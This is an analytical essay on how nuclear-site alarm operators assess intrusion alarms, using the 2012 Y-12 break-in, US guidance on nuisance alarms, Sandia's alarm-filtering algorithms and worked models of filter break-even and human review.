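When a sensor at a nuclear site sets off an alarm, an operator in the alarm station acknowledges it on a console, looks at a camera view of the area and judges the cause. Security staff call this judgment "assessment". If the alarm may be real, the operator sends officers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, requires assessment because weather and other harmless causes can set off sensors. According to the commission's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment*, staff can watch the area on camera, look from a guard tower or go there in person. Some camera systems can also replay the moment the alarm went off.

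The US Department of Energy oversees the country's nuclear weapons sites. Its guidance, *Analysis and Evaluation of the Operability and Reliability of the Intrusion Detection* (2016), includes a flowchart that operators use to give an alarm one of five labels: true, authorised, nuisance, unresolved or false. A true alarm is a real or attempted intrusion, and an authorised alarm comes from an expected activity, such as maintenance or a planned test. An alarm is "unresolved" while staff investigate it and becomes a "false alarm" if they never find the cause. Signal detection theory uses "false alarm" differently, so "unexplained alarm" is a clearer name for these events, which may come from a loose connection or a failed component.

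Nobody can tell from records kept this way how often operators miss an intrusion. If an operator mistakes an intruder on the screen for a deer, the alarm is recorded as a nuisance alarm. If the operator sees nothing and nobody finds a cause, it is recorded as unexplained. Staff learn of the mistake only if the alarm was part of a test or someone later finds the intruder.

A formula in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons sites, shows how much depends on the operator:

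**Probability of detection = probability of a sensor alarm × probability of correct assessment**

Suppose that sensors react to 95% of intrusions. If operators missed 30% of the resulting alarms, the share of tools that volunteers missed at 1% prevalence in the 2005 baggage experiment, the site would detect only about 67% of intrusions. The slides also list the nuisance alarm rate as a factor in detection, but the product does not include it. If operators are subject to the low-prevalence effect, they would be less likely to assess real intrusions correctly as nuisance alarms became more common, so the nuisance alarm rate belongs in the second term.

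### Published alarm rates

US guidance sets targets for the number of unwanted alarms. The Department of Energy scores sites from 1 to 5 on the following scale, which counts nuisance, unexplained and unresolved alarms:

| Score | Exterior alarms | Interior alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (poor) | One every hour | One every 8 hours |
| 2 (moderate) | One every 4 hours | One every 24 hours |
| 3 (fair) | One every 8 hours | One every 10 days |
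| 4 (good) | One every 24 hours | One every 100 days |
| 5 (excellent) | One every 48 hours | One every 200 days |

The department's sample calculations give an alarm rate per sensor, so the number of alarms an operator receives depends on how many sensors report to the station. A hundred exterior sensors would produce 50 alarms a day at the best score and 2,400 at the worst.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide for civilian plants, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), proposes a design goal of at most one nuisance alarm and one unexplained alarm per zone per day. After a new system's first year, the site would use its own data to set rates that suit local conditions. The draft followed the commission's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, which found the previous edition technically outdated. The commission also considered International Atomic Energy Agency recommendations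 on making perimeter detection a fundamental part of a site's security plan.

The draft guide advises that zones should typically be no longer than 100 metres. A two-kilometre perimeter would have about 20 zones, and a site that just met the goal would get 40 unwanted alarms a day, or 14,600 a year. With one real intrusion a year, prevalence would be about 0.007%. That is less than a hundredth of the lowest prevalence in the 2005 baggage experiment and about a twentieth of Mitroff and Biggs's cutoff for ultra-rare items in the Airport Scanner game.

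### How the task differs from baggage search

Unlike a baggage screener, who has no particular reason to suspect most bags, an alarm operator knows that either something has triggered a sensor or the sensor is faulty, and knows where to look. This should reduce the part of the low-prevalence effect caused by ending a search too soon. The operator's decision criterion would still matter, as it did in Gillies and Kosovicheva's study for road hazards that participants had already found.

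The operator also has to explain the alarm. A screener who finds nothing clears the bag, but an operator looks for a cause, and a gust of wind is nearly always a plausible one. Choosing among five labels might keep operators from answering out of habit, as Nakashima and colleagues suggested naming lesions might, but on a windy night "nuisance" could become the habitual answer.

Operators also work under time pressure, though they have longer than the six seconds or so a screener has for each bag. The Department of Energy gives its top score to stations where operators take an average of 20 seconds or less to acknowledge an alarm and begin the response, and its lowest to those where they take more than a minute. Operators may also be answering the radio or controlling access to buildings. A station gets the lowest score for extra duties if, among other problems, operators switch tasks more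 than 15 times in half an hour while responding to alarms.

An operator who is unsure about an alarm can send an officer to check it, much as a screener can send a bag for a hand search. But at 40 unwanted alarms a day, sending an officer to each one would keep a patrol busy for most of the shift.

Tests probably produce nearly all the realistic intrusions that operators see. However, the department classifies an expected test as an authorised alarm, and warns that operators who constantly react to authorised alarms will become complacent. An operator who knows that a colleague is at the fence also learns little about how likely a real intruder is. An unannounced test is closer to the fake weapons that airports project onto X-ray images, because the operator has to treat it as real until told otherwise. It also gives the operator feedback after a miss.

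### The night of 28 July 2012

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for the US nuclear weapons programme. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters reached and defaced its storage building for highly enriched uranium. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), published a month later, describes how guards responded.

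The sensors raised alarms, and staff noticed them immediately, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera but did not notice the trespassers, who were in the picture. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. When the trespassers hammered on the building, officers assumed they were maintenance workers. The first officer to drive to the scene told investigators he had not noticed the trespassers until they approached his vehicle and surrendered.

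Under the training formula, the sensors worked but assessment failed. A review in May 2012 had found that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders, but the inspector general's office noted that the review had covered only the alarm system.

Faulty equipment made assessment harder. A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of service for about six months. The American Institute of Physics reported from a congressional hearing that two cameras had not been working, and that one only needed switching on while the other took 24 hours to repair. Officers told investigators that nobody informed them of such faults at the start of a shift, so they often discovered them only when they tried to check an alarm with the equipment.

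Some of the mistakes followed accepted practice. Site rules did not allow officers to assess alarms with a movable camera unless it was locked in position, but guard force officials believed the practice was acceptable. When equipment failed, managers relied on substitute measures, such as sending an officer to look, so repairs could wait. Officers also said that maintenance workers often appeared at night without warning. The National Nuclear Security Administration questioned this, and the site's shift office said night work went through an approval process that included the guard force. The investigators could not reconcile the two accounts.

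### How many alarms Y-12's operators handled

The 2012 inquiry gives no alarm rate, but it reports a senior security official's view that false alarm problems and the overuse of substitute measures may have made guards complacent. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) reports that Y-12 kept many of its old sensors and wiring cabinets when it installed a new alarm system called Argus. Argus was more sensitive than the previous system, and nuisance and unexplained alarms rose by nearly 25% when the site adopted it.

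From May 2012 to July 2014, these alarms averaged more than 35% of the alarms that operators handled each month. Operators told the auditors that the alarms repeatedly distracted them and made them less efficient. Cluttered maps on the new system also slowed their responses. Nearly a year before the break-in, staff had given the system's owner a list of almost 150 discrepancies, which grew to almost 200 a month later. The project manager postponed work on them until the system was in operation.

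Nearly all of the other 65% of alarms were probably authorised alarms, although the audit does not break them down. If so, removing the 35% that were nuisance or unexplained alarms would have raised the prevalence of intrusions among all alarms by a factor of only about 1.5. If the criterion shifted with prevalence at the rate seen in the 2005 baggage experiment, it would move by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

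The gain could be much larger if operators exclude alarms they know to be authorised when judging how common intrusions are. Nearly all the remaining alarms were nuisance or unexplained alarms. The average also covers two years in which Y-12 was trying to reduce alarms, so it may understate how many alarms operators were handling in the weeks before the break-in.

### What low prevalence can and cannot explain

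The failures at Y-12 fit a prevalence explanation to very different degrees.

| What happened | Could rarity explain it? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| An officer did not notice the trespassers on camera | Yes | A poor or brief view, haste |
| Officers took the hammering for maintenance | Yes | Poor communication about night work |
| An officer silenced an alarm without looking | Partly | Distrust of alarms, habit |
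| Nobody promptly sent an officer | Partly | Distrust of alarms, unclear procedures |
| Cameras were broken and officers did not know | No | Poor maintenance and management |
| The first officer at the scene did not secure it | No | Poor training or discipline |

The missed camera image resembles the laboratory finding that people can look straight at a rare target and not report it. The resemblance is loose because nobody recorded where the officer was looking or how clearly the trespassers appeared. The case also lacks a comparison with a time when intruders were common, so an officer who expected them every night might have missed the same image.

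The hammering is a clearer case of a high criterion. Hammering is strong evidence that people are present, but weak evidence that they are intruders if maintenance crews really did turn up at night without notice. The rarity of intruders would then justify demanding much more evidence before concluding that the people were hostile, but someone should still have checked, given the harm that could follow from missing an intruder beside a store of weapons-grade uranium.

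A filter that removed alarms caused by wind and animals would not have made this judgment easier. Maintenance workers move as purposefully as intruders, so a good filter should pass the alarms they trigger to the operator, and intruders would have been as rare as before among the people officers saw near the building. A reliable list of the night's scheduled work would have helped more, because officers could have seen from it that they had no reason to expect a crew.

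One officer silenced an alarm without looking, which fits distrust of the alarm better than the low-prevalence effect, in which people examine the evidence but apply a strict criterion to it. A filter that made alarms more credible might have led the officer to look, and might also have prompted someone to send an officer sooner. However, the inquiry does not report why the officer silenced the alarm, so simple negligence remains possible.

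*Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013) reports that after the break-in, Y-12 replaced its perimeter cameras, redesigned the alarm station and added staff there. The site claimed that nuisance and unexplained alarms had fallen significantly, but the passages Huotari quotes give no figure. Y-12 also installed 27,000 feet (about eight kilometres) of animal fencing to reduce nuisance alarms, according to the Times Free Press article *Y-12 touts improved security after breach*.

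Fencing of this kind stops animals from setting off sensors, so real intrusions make up a larger share of the alarms. It also avoids the main drawback of a filter, which could dismiss an alarm caused by a real intrusion. Repairing faulty sensors has the same advantages. The Department of Energy recommends comparing each sensor's daily alarm rate with its own past average and standard deviation, so that technicians can find sensors that have begun to malfunction.

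### Filters tested at Sandia

Sites can't stop the weather from setting off alarms, and engineers have turned to software to handle many of the alarms that remain. In *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*, Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories write that nuisance and unexplained alarms often overwhelm operators. Sandia is a US government laboratory that develops security systems for nuclear sites. Earlier work had shown that neural networks could recognise security targets in images with high accuracy, but when the Sandia team wrote their paper, security systems had rarely used deep learning to reduce unwanted alarms.

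Sandia has also developed an algorithm, Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), which combines alarms from several sensors to detect the purposeful movement that distinguishes a person from rain or foliage. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) lists radar, radio-frequency detectors, lidar (laser ranging), sonar and video among the compatible sensors. The algorithm uses machine learning along with older statistical methods, and determines when sensors need to agree and when an alarm from one is enough.

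The published reductions in nuisance alarms are very large. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) describes a rainy day when radar and video produced about 5,000 alarms at a test perimeter. After the algorithm combined them, no nuisance alarms remained. Without it, an operator would have received an alarm every 17 seconds on average, which is less than the time allowed for acknowledging one under the Energy Department's top score.

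*Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports tests of drone detection with three radars. Alone, the radars produced 33, 60 and 509 nuisance alarms a day. When an algorithm combined each radar with a radio-frequency detector, there were between two and four a day. Over 95 drone flights, the combined systems also detected between 10% and 83% more drones than the radars alone, in relative terms. An algorithm that combines sensors can catch threats that one of them misses, whereas a filter for mammograms can only remove cases from a radiologist's list.

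In another test, testers tried to cross an area beyond a fence 140 times, 35 times in each of four ways of moving, and the system detected every attempt. With so few attempts, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the system detects at least 92% of crossings of each kind. It could miss the rest without raising an alarm for an operator to assess, and better assessment of other alarms would have to offset that loss. The researchers also measured nuisance alarms for only 28 hours, too short to cover different seasons. They have since run 576 tests at a simulated small modular reactor, a compact type of nuclear plant, and Russell reports that the system exceeded the Energy Department's requirements there.

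These tests measured the equipment, so in the training formula they concern the probability of a sensor alarm. Measuring the probability of correct assessment would require testing operators with and without the filter. As of April 2026, Sandia was still seeking acceptance from regulators. It expected to finish a vulnerability assessment in June 2026 and commercialisation in September 2028, so operators at working nuclear plants may have little experience with the algorithm for some time.

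If the filter performs as well in use as in the drone tests, it would change prevalence far more than removing Y-12's nuisance and unexplained alarms would have. Reducing 509 nuisance alarms a day to four without losing any real threats would make the odds that an alarm is real about 127 times as high. But the tests did not include the authorised activity of a working site, and alarms from that activity would keep the share of real threats lower.

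### Distrust of alarms and long watches

Many security specialists believe that frequent nuisance alarms make guards less effective. Russell and Stern, in *Advancing Intrusion Detection Sensor Performance Using Deliberate Motion Analytics*, state that these alarms make security staff complacent. In the abstract of another paper, Russell writes that high nuisance alarm rates significantly undermine detection. The Energy Department holds that every unplanned alarm without a threat behind it, whatever the cause, affects operators' faith in the system. None of these professional judgments comes with a measurement of how often operators miss a real alarm.

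Laboratory evidence suggests that people sometimes keep responding to an aid that is usually wrong. In the low-prevalence session of Kunar and colleagues' 2017 experiment, only about one in 20 of the aid's red boxes surrounded a cancer. People still missed fewer of the cancers inside boxes than the unaided group missed overall, so they had not learned to ignore the boxes.

However, checking a box took about a second, and participants saw many correct boxes in a short time. An alarm operator may assess nuisance alarms for months without a real one, and checking thoroughly may mean sending someone out in the rain. The experiment shows that a 95% error rate is not enough by itself to make people ignore an aid, but not what happens after 10,000 consecutive nuisance alarms.

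Alarm stations already collect data that could help distinguish distrust from the low-prevalence effect. An operator who distrusts alarms should acknowledge them slowly or skip the camera view, whereas one who has come to need more evidence before calling something an intrusion, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, may respond promptly, look at the picture and still mislabel an intrusion. If a filter shortened acknowledgement times but operators mislabelled as many test intrusions as before, it would have restored their trust without changing their judgment. Acknowledgement times are an imperfect guide because poor equipment and too many simultaneous alarms can also lengthen them.

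A filter would also leave operators with much less to do. With the busiest of Sandia's three radars, alarms would come every six hours on average instead of every three minutes. In Buser's field study, airport screeners' hit rate fell over an hour only when they had many images per minute, so a lighter load might help operators stay accurate. But even the less busy screeners had a steady supply of bags, and the study did not test people who wait hours between decisions.

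Most vigilance experiments use brief signals, but a sensor alarm makes a sound, stays on the console until someone acknowledges it and may come with a video that the operator can replay. A lapse of attention would therefore delay an assessment more often than prevent one. Live cameras have none of these features, so the vigilance decrement is a greater concern when operators monitor them. A filter might give operators more time to watch the live video, or they might come to believe that the software will detect anything important.

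The published figures for nuclear sites described here cover alarms, staged intrusions and response times. They don't include miss rates for alarm station operators at two different prevalences, so we can only infer from other fields that the low-prevalence effect applies to these operators. The Energy Department also scores operators on performance tests, but the tests cover procedures and record-keeping as well as alarm response, so the scores aren't hit rates. Operators who know they are being tested may also look harder than they do on an ordinary night.

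Unannounced test intrusions could directly measure whether a filter reduces misses, but slowly. Suppose operators missed 30% of the tests before a site installed a filter and 12% afterwards, the same difference as between the clinic and the laboratory in the 2013 mammography study. The site would need about 80 tests in each period to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At one test a week, that would take about three years. Tests this frequent might also weaken the low-prevalence effect they were meant to measure, because one test among 280 unwanted alarms a week would make prevalence about 0.36%, some 50 times as high as with one real intrusion a year.

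## A worked example of filtering alarms at a nuclear site

Without published miss rates for alarm station operators, nobody can forecast what a filter would do at a particular nuclear site, but a hypothetical example can show which numbers determine whether a filter helps. Suppose a site's sensors produce 100,000 alarms a year, or about 274 a day. Ten of them come from real intrusions or from unannounced tests that operators believe are real, so prevalence is 0.01%.

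By US standards, this site has far too many nuisance alarms. If it had 20 perimeter zones, each would produce nearly 14 a day, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide calls for maintenance whenever a zone has more than one a day. But the prevalence is realistic, at least for alarms on computer networks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines alerts at a security operations centre, where analysts look for attacks on an organisation's network. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks.

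At that rate, the centre's analysts would still see between two and 13 true attacks a day, about as many as the operators in this example see in months or a year. Another 27% of the alerts came from attempted attacks that failed. If analysts counted attempts as targets, prevalence would rise from 0.01% to about 27%. Managers of a physical site similarly have to decide whether, for example, a trespasser who shakes the fence and leaves counts as a target. In this example, all ten threats are intrusions that an operator should report, and every other alarm is a nuisance alarm.

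The site installs a filter that passes 98% of threats and 5% of nuisance alarms. The formulas for prevalence in the flagged and cleared streams give these results:

| | Alarms a year | Threats a year | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Flagged stream | 5,009 | 9.8 | 0.2% |
| Cleared stream | 94,991 | 0.2 | 0.0002%, or 2 in a million |

The fractions are long-run averages, so the filter clears one real threat every five years. It makes real threats about 20 times as common among the alarms that operators see, but only one flagged alarm in 511 is real.

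### The break-even rule

Let s be the filter's sensitivity, H₀ the operators' hit rate before the filter, and H₁ their hit rate on the threats that the filter flags. If nobody reviews the cleared alarms, the site detects a share s × H₁ of the threats. Filtering therefore raises detection only if:

**s × H₁ > H₀**

Suppose operators found 70% of threats before the site installed the filter. Because the filter passes 98% of threats, operators must now find more than 71.4% of the flagged threats (70% ÷ 98%) to improve on that rate. With a filter that passes only 90% of threats, they would have to find more than 77.8%. If a filter's sensitivity is lower than the old hit rate, the site will find a smaller share of threats than before, even if operators catch every one that is flagged.

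Many simulations of filters assume that people judge the remaining cases as they did before. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, point out that under this assumption a filter can reduce false alarms but can never raise the share of cancers that radiologists find. In one US data set, a filter that removed 19.3% of mammograms would have lowered the share of cancers found from 90.6% to 90.1% and raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 93.5% to 94.2%.

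Fan and colleagues compared such gains and losses by weighting each by its importance. For US mammography, they used an earlier estimate that correctly identifying a woman with cancer is worth 162 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy one. With that weight, they could not conclude that the filter had significantly improved screening.

To apply the same method to the invented site, suppose that operators mistake 1% of nuisance alarms for intrusions and that the filter changes neither this rate nor their hit rate. The filter would reduce needless dispatches of officers from about 1,000 a year to 50, but the site would detect 6.86 intrusions a year instead of 7. The filter would be worth having unless detecting one intrusion is worth more than avoiding about 6,800 needless dispatches, which may well be the case at a site that stores weapons-grade uranium.

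### How operators might respond to the higher prevalence

With the 98% filter, operators need to improve only slightly to break even. Under the usual normal model, their hit rate rises from 70% to 71.4% if their decision criterion shifts by about 0.04 standard deviations. In the 2005 baggage experiment, a tenfold change in prevalence shifted the criterion by about 0.47 standard deviations. If the shift remained proportional to the logarithm of the change in prevalence at much lower prevalence, a twentyfold increase would shift the criterion by about 0.61 and raise the hit rate to 87%.

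The linear relation in Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis gives a very different answer. The filter raises prevalence by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the criterion would hardly move. A third possibility is that operators who get no feedback respond like the volunteers in the galaxy study, who missed more of a class when it became more common. This table shows how many of the ten threats the site would detect in each case:

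| Response to the filter | New hit rate | Threats detected, 98% filter | Threats detected, 90% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic shift | 87% | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Almost no shift | 70% | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Reversed shift, as with the galaxies | 54% | 5.3 | 4.9 |

Operators detected seven threats without a filter. Whether the filter helps therefore depends much more on how operators respond than on the few threats it clears.

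The Airport Scanner data favour the logarithmic relation, and so does some evidence from computer security. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes work by Sawyer and Hancock in which people's ability to spot malicious emails declined logarithmically as those emails became rarer. But Evans and colleagues judged that tripling the prevalence of cancer in their hospital's mammograms was unlikely to change radiologists' behaviour, whereas a logarithmic relation would predict a shift of more than 0.2 standard deviations.

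These relations also may not apply to an alarm station, because laboratory trials follow each other at a steady pace, so people wait longer between targets when targets are rarer. A filter removes harmless alarms but doesn't change how often intruders come. Operators at the invented site would see a threat about every 37 days with or without it. The filter raises prevalence, the share of alarms that are real, twentyfold, which would matter if operators' expectations depend on that share. If their expectations depend instead on how long ago the last real intrusion happened, the filter would change almost nothing. An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by removing harmless items and leaving gaps in their place.

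### Using the mammography figures

The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study found 70% of the inserted cancers when prevalence was about 1% and 88% when it was 50%. If alarm operators improved by the same amount, a filter would break even at a sensitivity of 70/88, or about 80%. It could then apparently clear a fifth of all intrusions without reducing the share detected.

However, the filter would also have to raise prevalence to 50%. If prevalence started at 1%, a filter with 80% sensitivity could pass only about 0.8% of harmless items. Sandia's drone tests achieved a similar reduction with one radar. The invented site starts at 0.01%, so its filter could pass only about 0.008% of nuisance alarms, or eight of 99,990 a year. Operators would get about 16 alarms a year, half of them real, and would find seven threats, the same number as before.

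The radiologists' figures fit an alarm station poorly. In the clinic, the radiologists gave false alarms on 20% of healthy cases. At that rate, operators at the invented site would send officers to about 20,000 nuisance alarms a year, or 55 a day. Real operators must treat far fewer alarms as genuine, so there is no reason to expect their hit rate to be 70% or to rise to 88%.

The improvement to 88% may also be partly due to the move from the clinic to the laboratory. The radiologists could compare nearly half of the mammograms with the same woman's earlier ones, whereas an alarm operator usually has a short clip of whatever set off the sensor. The calculation illustrates how the threats a filter discards offset the extra threats an operator catches, but it does not predict either quantity for alarms.

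### Threats that operators would have missed anyway

A filter does less harm if the threats it clears are the ones operators would have missed. Suppose the 98% filter clears two threats in every 100 and operators would have missed both. They would still detect 70 threats, or 71.4% of the 98 that reach them. The filter's gross loss would be two threats, but its net loss would be zero even if operators judged alarms as before. Any improvement in their judgment would be a net gain.

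In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) work out how this depends on the agreement between filter and reader. In their model, the filter and the reader each score every case, and a case counts as positive only if both scores are above their thresholds. The more closely the scores agree on cases with disease, the more of those cases pass both thresholds. For healthy cases, disagreement is better, because the filter is then more likely to have removed the cases that the reader would wrongly flag. Their projections from three sets of mammography data were consistent with the theory.

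One of their illustrations uses a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores for cases with disease. At that correlation, the operators at the invented site would have found only about 35% of the threats that a 90% filter cleared, compared with 70% if the scores were unrelated. If they judged the flagged alarms as before, the site would lose about 3.5 detections per 100 threats because of the filter, instead of seven.

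Agreement between the filter and the operator probably depends on what data the filter uses. If it uses the same video clip as the operator, both may miss an intruder in fog. A filter that relies on radar might clear someone whom the operator would have recognised at once on camera. Radar could still be useful for raising extra alarms, but using it to suppress them would be riskier. Deliberate attackers make the problem worse, because they may learn which movements the filter clears and use only those. The filter's 98% sensitivity in tests would then be a poor estimate of how often it detects them.

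### Reviewing a sample of cleared alarms

Staff could check some of the cleared alarms for threats. If they review a share r of them and recognise a share H₂ of the threats they see, the break-even rule becomes:

**s × H₁ + r × (1 − s) × H₂ > H₀**

If staff reviewed all 94,991 alarms cleared by the 98% filter and recognised half of the threats among them, total detection would rise by one percentage point. With the 90% filter, it would rise by five points. Reviewing a tenth of the alarms would provide a tenth of these gains. Staff would also have to review the alarms immediately, because they cannot stop an intrusion that they discover on the next day's recordings.

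*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a paper on software that sorts cyber alerts, recommends several measures for checking a filter, including the negative predictive value, which is the share of dismissed alerts that really are harmless. When threats are as rare as they are at the invented site, a value close to 100% is no evidence of a good filter. The site's filter would score 99.9998%, but a worthless filter that dismissed every alarm would still score 99.99%, because only 0.01% of the alarms are real.

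The same paper reports the false-negative rate, the share of attacks that the software wrongly dismisses. This rate does distinguish the two filters, since it is 2% for the 98% filter and 100% for the worthless one. But to estimate it from cleared alarms, staff have to find threats among them, and a random sample of 1,000 alarms cleared by the 98% filter would have only a 0.2% chance of containing one. If the filter cleared half of all threats, the chance would still be only 5%. Finding no threats in the sample therefore does not show whether the filter is excellent or terrible.

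Staged intrusions are a much better check on the filter, because the site knows that each one is a threat. Staff can also choose which cleared alarms to review, such as those that scored just below the filter's threshold. The cleared stream as a whole contains only about two threats per million alarms, so these reviewers would face an extreme version of the low-prevalence effect. Adding 20 recorded test intrusions to every 1,000 clips would raise prevalence to about 2% and show how many threats the reviewers miss.

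Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could check quality in this way, by inserting known cases into routine work. Radiologists in their study learned that a case had been inserted only if they tried to report it as abnormal, so they never heard about the cancers they missed. A site that wants reviewers to learn from the test clips would have to tell them about their misses too.

Reviewing cleared alarms can also show whether the filter has come to suppress too much. *The Exclusion Ratchet* distinguishes sorting individual cyber alerts from narrowing the rule that produces them, which permanently removes a whole class of alerts, and these exclusions accumulate. At a physical site, staff might exclude alarms from one stretch of fence because deer graze there, then leave the exclusion in place after the deer have gone. Few reviewers would ever find an intruder among those alarms, but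 they could easily see that deer no longer graze there.

### More time for each alarm

An operator who spends a minute on each of 274 alarms a day is busy 19% of the time. If alarms arrive at random, about one intrusion alarm in five has to wait while the operator finishes another. After the filter, about one in 100 waits. The National Nuclear Security Administration's training slides list the time needed for communication and assessment as a factor in detection, so a shorter wait could matter even if the operator's judgment stays the same.

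Alarms do not arrive evenly, however. Suppose operators find 80% of threats in calm weather but only 40% in storms, when the console fills with nuisance alarms, and a quarter of intrusions happen in storms. Overall, they find 70%. If the filter removed enough alarms for them to find 80% in any weather, the site would detect 78.4% of threats, even if the decision criterion did not change. If intruders always chose stormy nights, detection would nearly double, from 40% to 78.4%. These figures assume that the filter works as well in a storm, which a site would need to test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide recommends bad weather as a realistic time to look for weaknesses in a perimeter.

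Operators may not use the extra time to look at each alarm more carefully. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, 51 people, recruited mainly from computing students, judged 50 alarms about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half of the alarms were real attacks in one group, compared with 14% in the other. Participants were not told whether their answers were right.

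The people who saw fewer real attacks took longer over each alarm, averaging 21.4 seconds compared with 15.6 for the other group. This is the opposite of the early quitting seen in searches for rare targets. They found an average of 69% of the attacks, compared with 78% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. A filter might therefore make operators faster but not more thorough.

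The experiment also found that a median of 80% of the alarms people escalated were real when attacks were common, compared with 33% when they were rare. Most of this difference, which the paper presents as a substantial improvement in accuracy, arises simply because more of the alarms were real to begin with. The group averages imply that people who saw many attacks escalated roughly 28% of the harmless alarms. If they had made errors at the same rates in the other group's mix, only about 31% of their escalations would have been correct. The filter would therefore reduce wasted patrols even if operators were no better at recognising intruders.

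### Live cameras and patrols

Operators can also detect intruders without an alarm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide describes camera surveillance and random patrols inside the protected area as a backup in case someone bypasses the perimeter sensors. If the filter changes how closely operators watch the live cameras, that could add to the filter's benefit or cancel it.

Suppose the sensors react to 90% of intrusions, the detection rate that the guide sets as a design goal, and v is the chance that someone spots an intruder on a live camera or patrol. If the two ways of detecting an intruder are independent, total detection is:

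**v + (1 − v) × 0.9 × s × H₁**

Before the site installs the filter, s is 1 and the hit rate is 70%. The values of v in this table are invented:

| | Share of alarmed threats detected (s × H₁) | Spotted without an alarm (v) | Total detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Same hit rate, closer watching | 69% | 30% | 73% |
| Hit rate of 73%, less watching | 72% | 10% | 68% |
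| Hit rate of 87%, no watching | 85% | 0% | 77% |

A filter that fails the break-even rule can still raise total detection if operators spend the time it saves watching the cameras, and one that barely passes can lower total detection if they rely on the software and stop watching. Only a large improvement in the hit rate would outweigh a complete loss of live detection. A trial that measures only how operators handle flagged alarms could therefore give the wrong result for the site as a whole.

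The filter would also not help detect the 10% of intruders who set off no sensor. If operators stopped watching the cameras, the site would detect none of these intruders. An attacker who knew how to avoid the sensors would benefit from the filter even if average detection rose.

### How much a site can learn from its tests

With ten threats a year, operators cannot tell from experience whether the filter has helped. If the detection rate stayed at 70%, they would still find nine or ten threats in about 15% of years. If it rose to 85%, they would find seven or fewer in about 18% of years.

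Even a perfect record in many more tests leaves considerable doubt. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect record at the usual 95% confidence. For more than about 30 tests, that rate is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 100 test intrusions without a miss, the miss rate could still be about 3%. To show that a filter passes at least 98% of threats, a site would need 149 tests without a miss.

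The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for much less in its draft guide. Testers should cross each segment of the perimeter 30 times without a missed detection, which is enough to show at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. If the system misses one crossing and testers find no fault, they can continue to 40 tests and accept 39 detections, or to 50 and accept 48. Neither alternative reaches 95% confidence, because a system that detects exactly 90% of crossings would achieve at least 39 out of 40 about 8% of the time and at least 48 out of 50 about 11% of the time.

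These crossings test the sensors and not the operators, because under the guide the tester should notify the alarm stations before each routine weekly test. With 20 zones, that makes 1,040 crossings a year in which operators know what caused the alarm. If the site kept a tenth of them secret from the operators, it would have 104 realistic tests a year. A supervisor would have to know about each one so that armed officers did not treat the tester as an intruder.

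With 104 secret tests, about 0.11% of all alarms and 2.2% of flagged alarms would involve a real or apparent threat. The tests might also improve operators' judgment. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites a study by Dutt and others in which people practised on cyber alarms before judging a new set. Those whose practice alarms were 52% real attacks later found more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than those whose practice alarms were 12% real attacks.

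Even 104 tests a year could reveal only a large change. A site would need about 16,000 tests before installing the filter and 16,000 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 70% to 71.4%, the break-even value for the 98% filter, so it could never confirm that a filter only just breaks even. The site can measure the filter's own sensitivity more easily by running the software, without operators, on recordings of many staged intrusions. But 100 recordings of the same guard crossing the same stretch of grass provide much less evidence than recordings of 100 different attempts.

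### A model with a fixed human accuracy

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, reach a different conclusion about human review. In their simulation, three layers of software detect 98.4% of attacks on a network and wrongly flag 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a share r of the alerts, chosen at random, and recognise 90% of the attacks among them. The system acts automatically on every alert that nobody reviews, so the share of attacks it detects is:

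**0.984 × [0.9 × r + (1 − r)]**

When analysts review 12% of alerts, the system detects 97.1% of attacks. Reviewing every alert lowers detection to 88.5%, but also cuts false alarms from 12.6% of harmless events to 0.7%. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that full human review is not the best policy for detection. This follows from their assumption that every unreviewed alert about an attack counts as a detection, which means a fallible reviewer can only reduce the number of detections. In the alarm example, by contrast, nobody acts on the cleared alarms, so every threat among them is missed.

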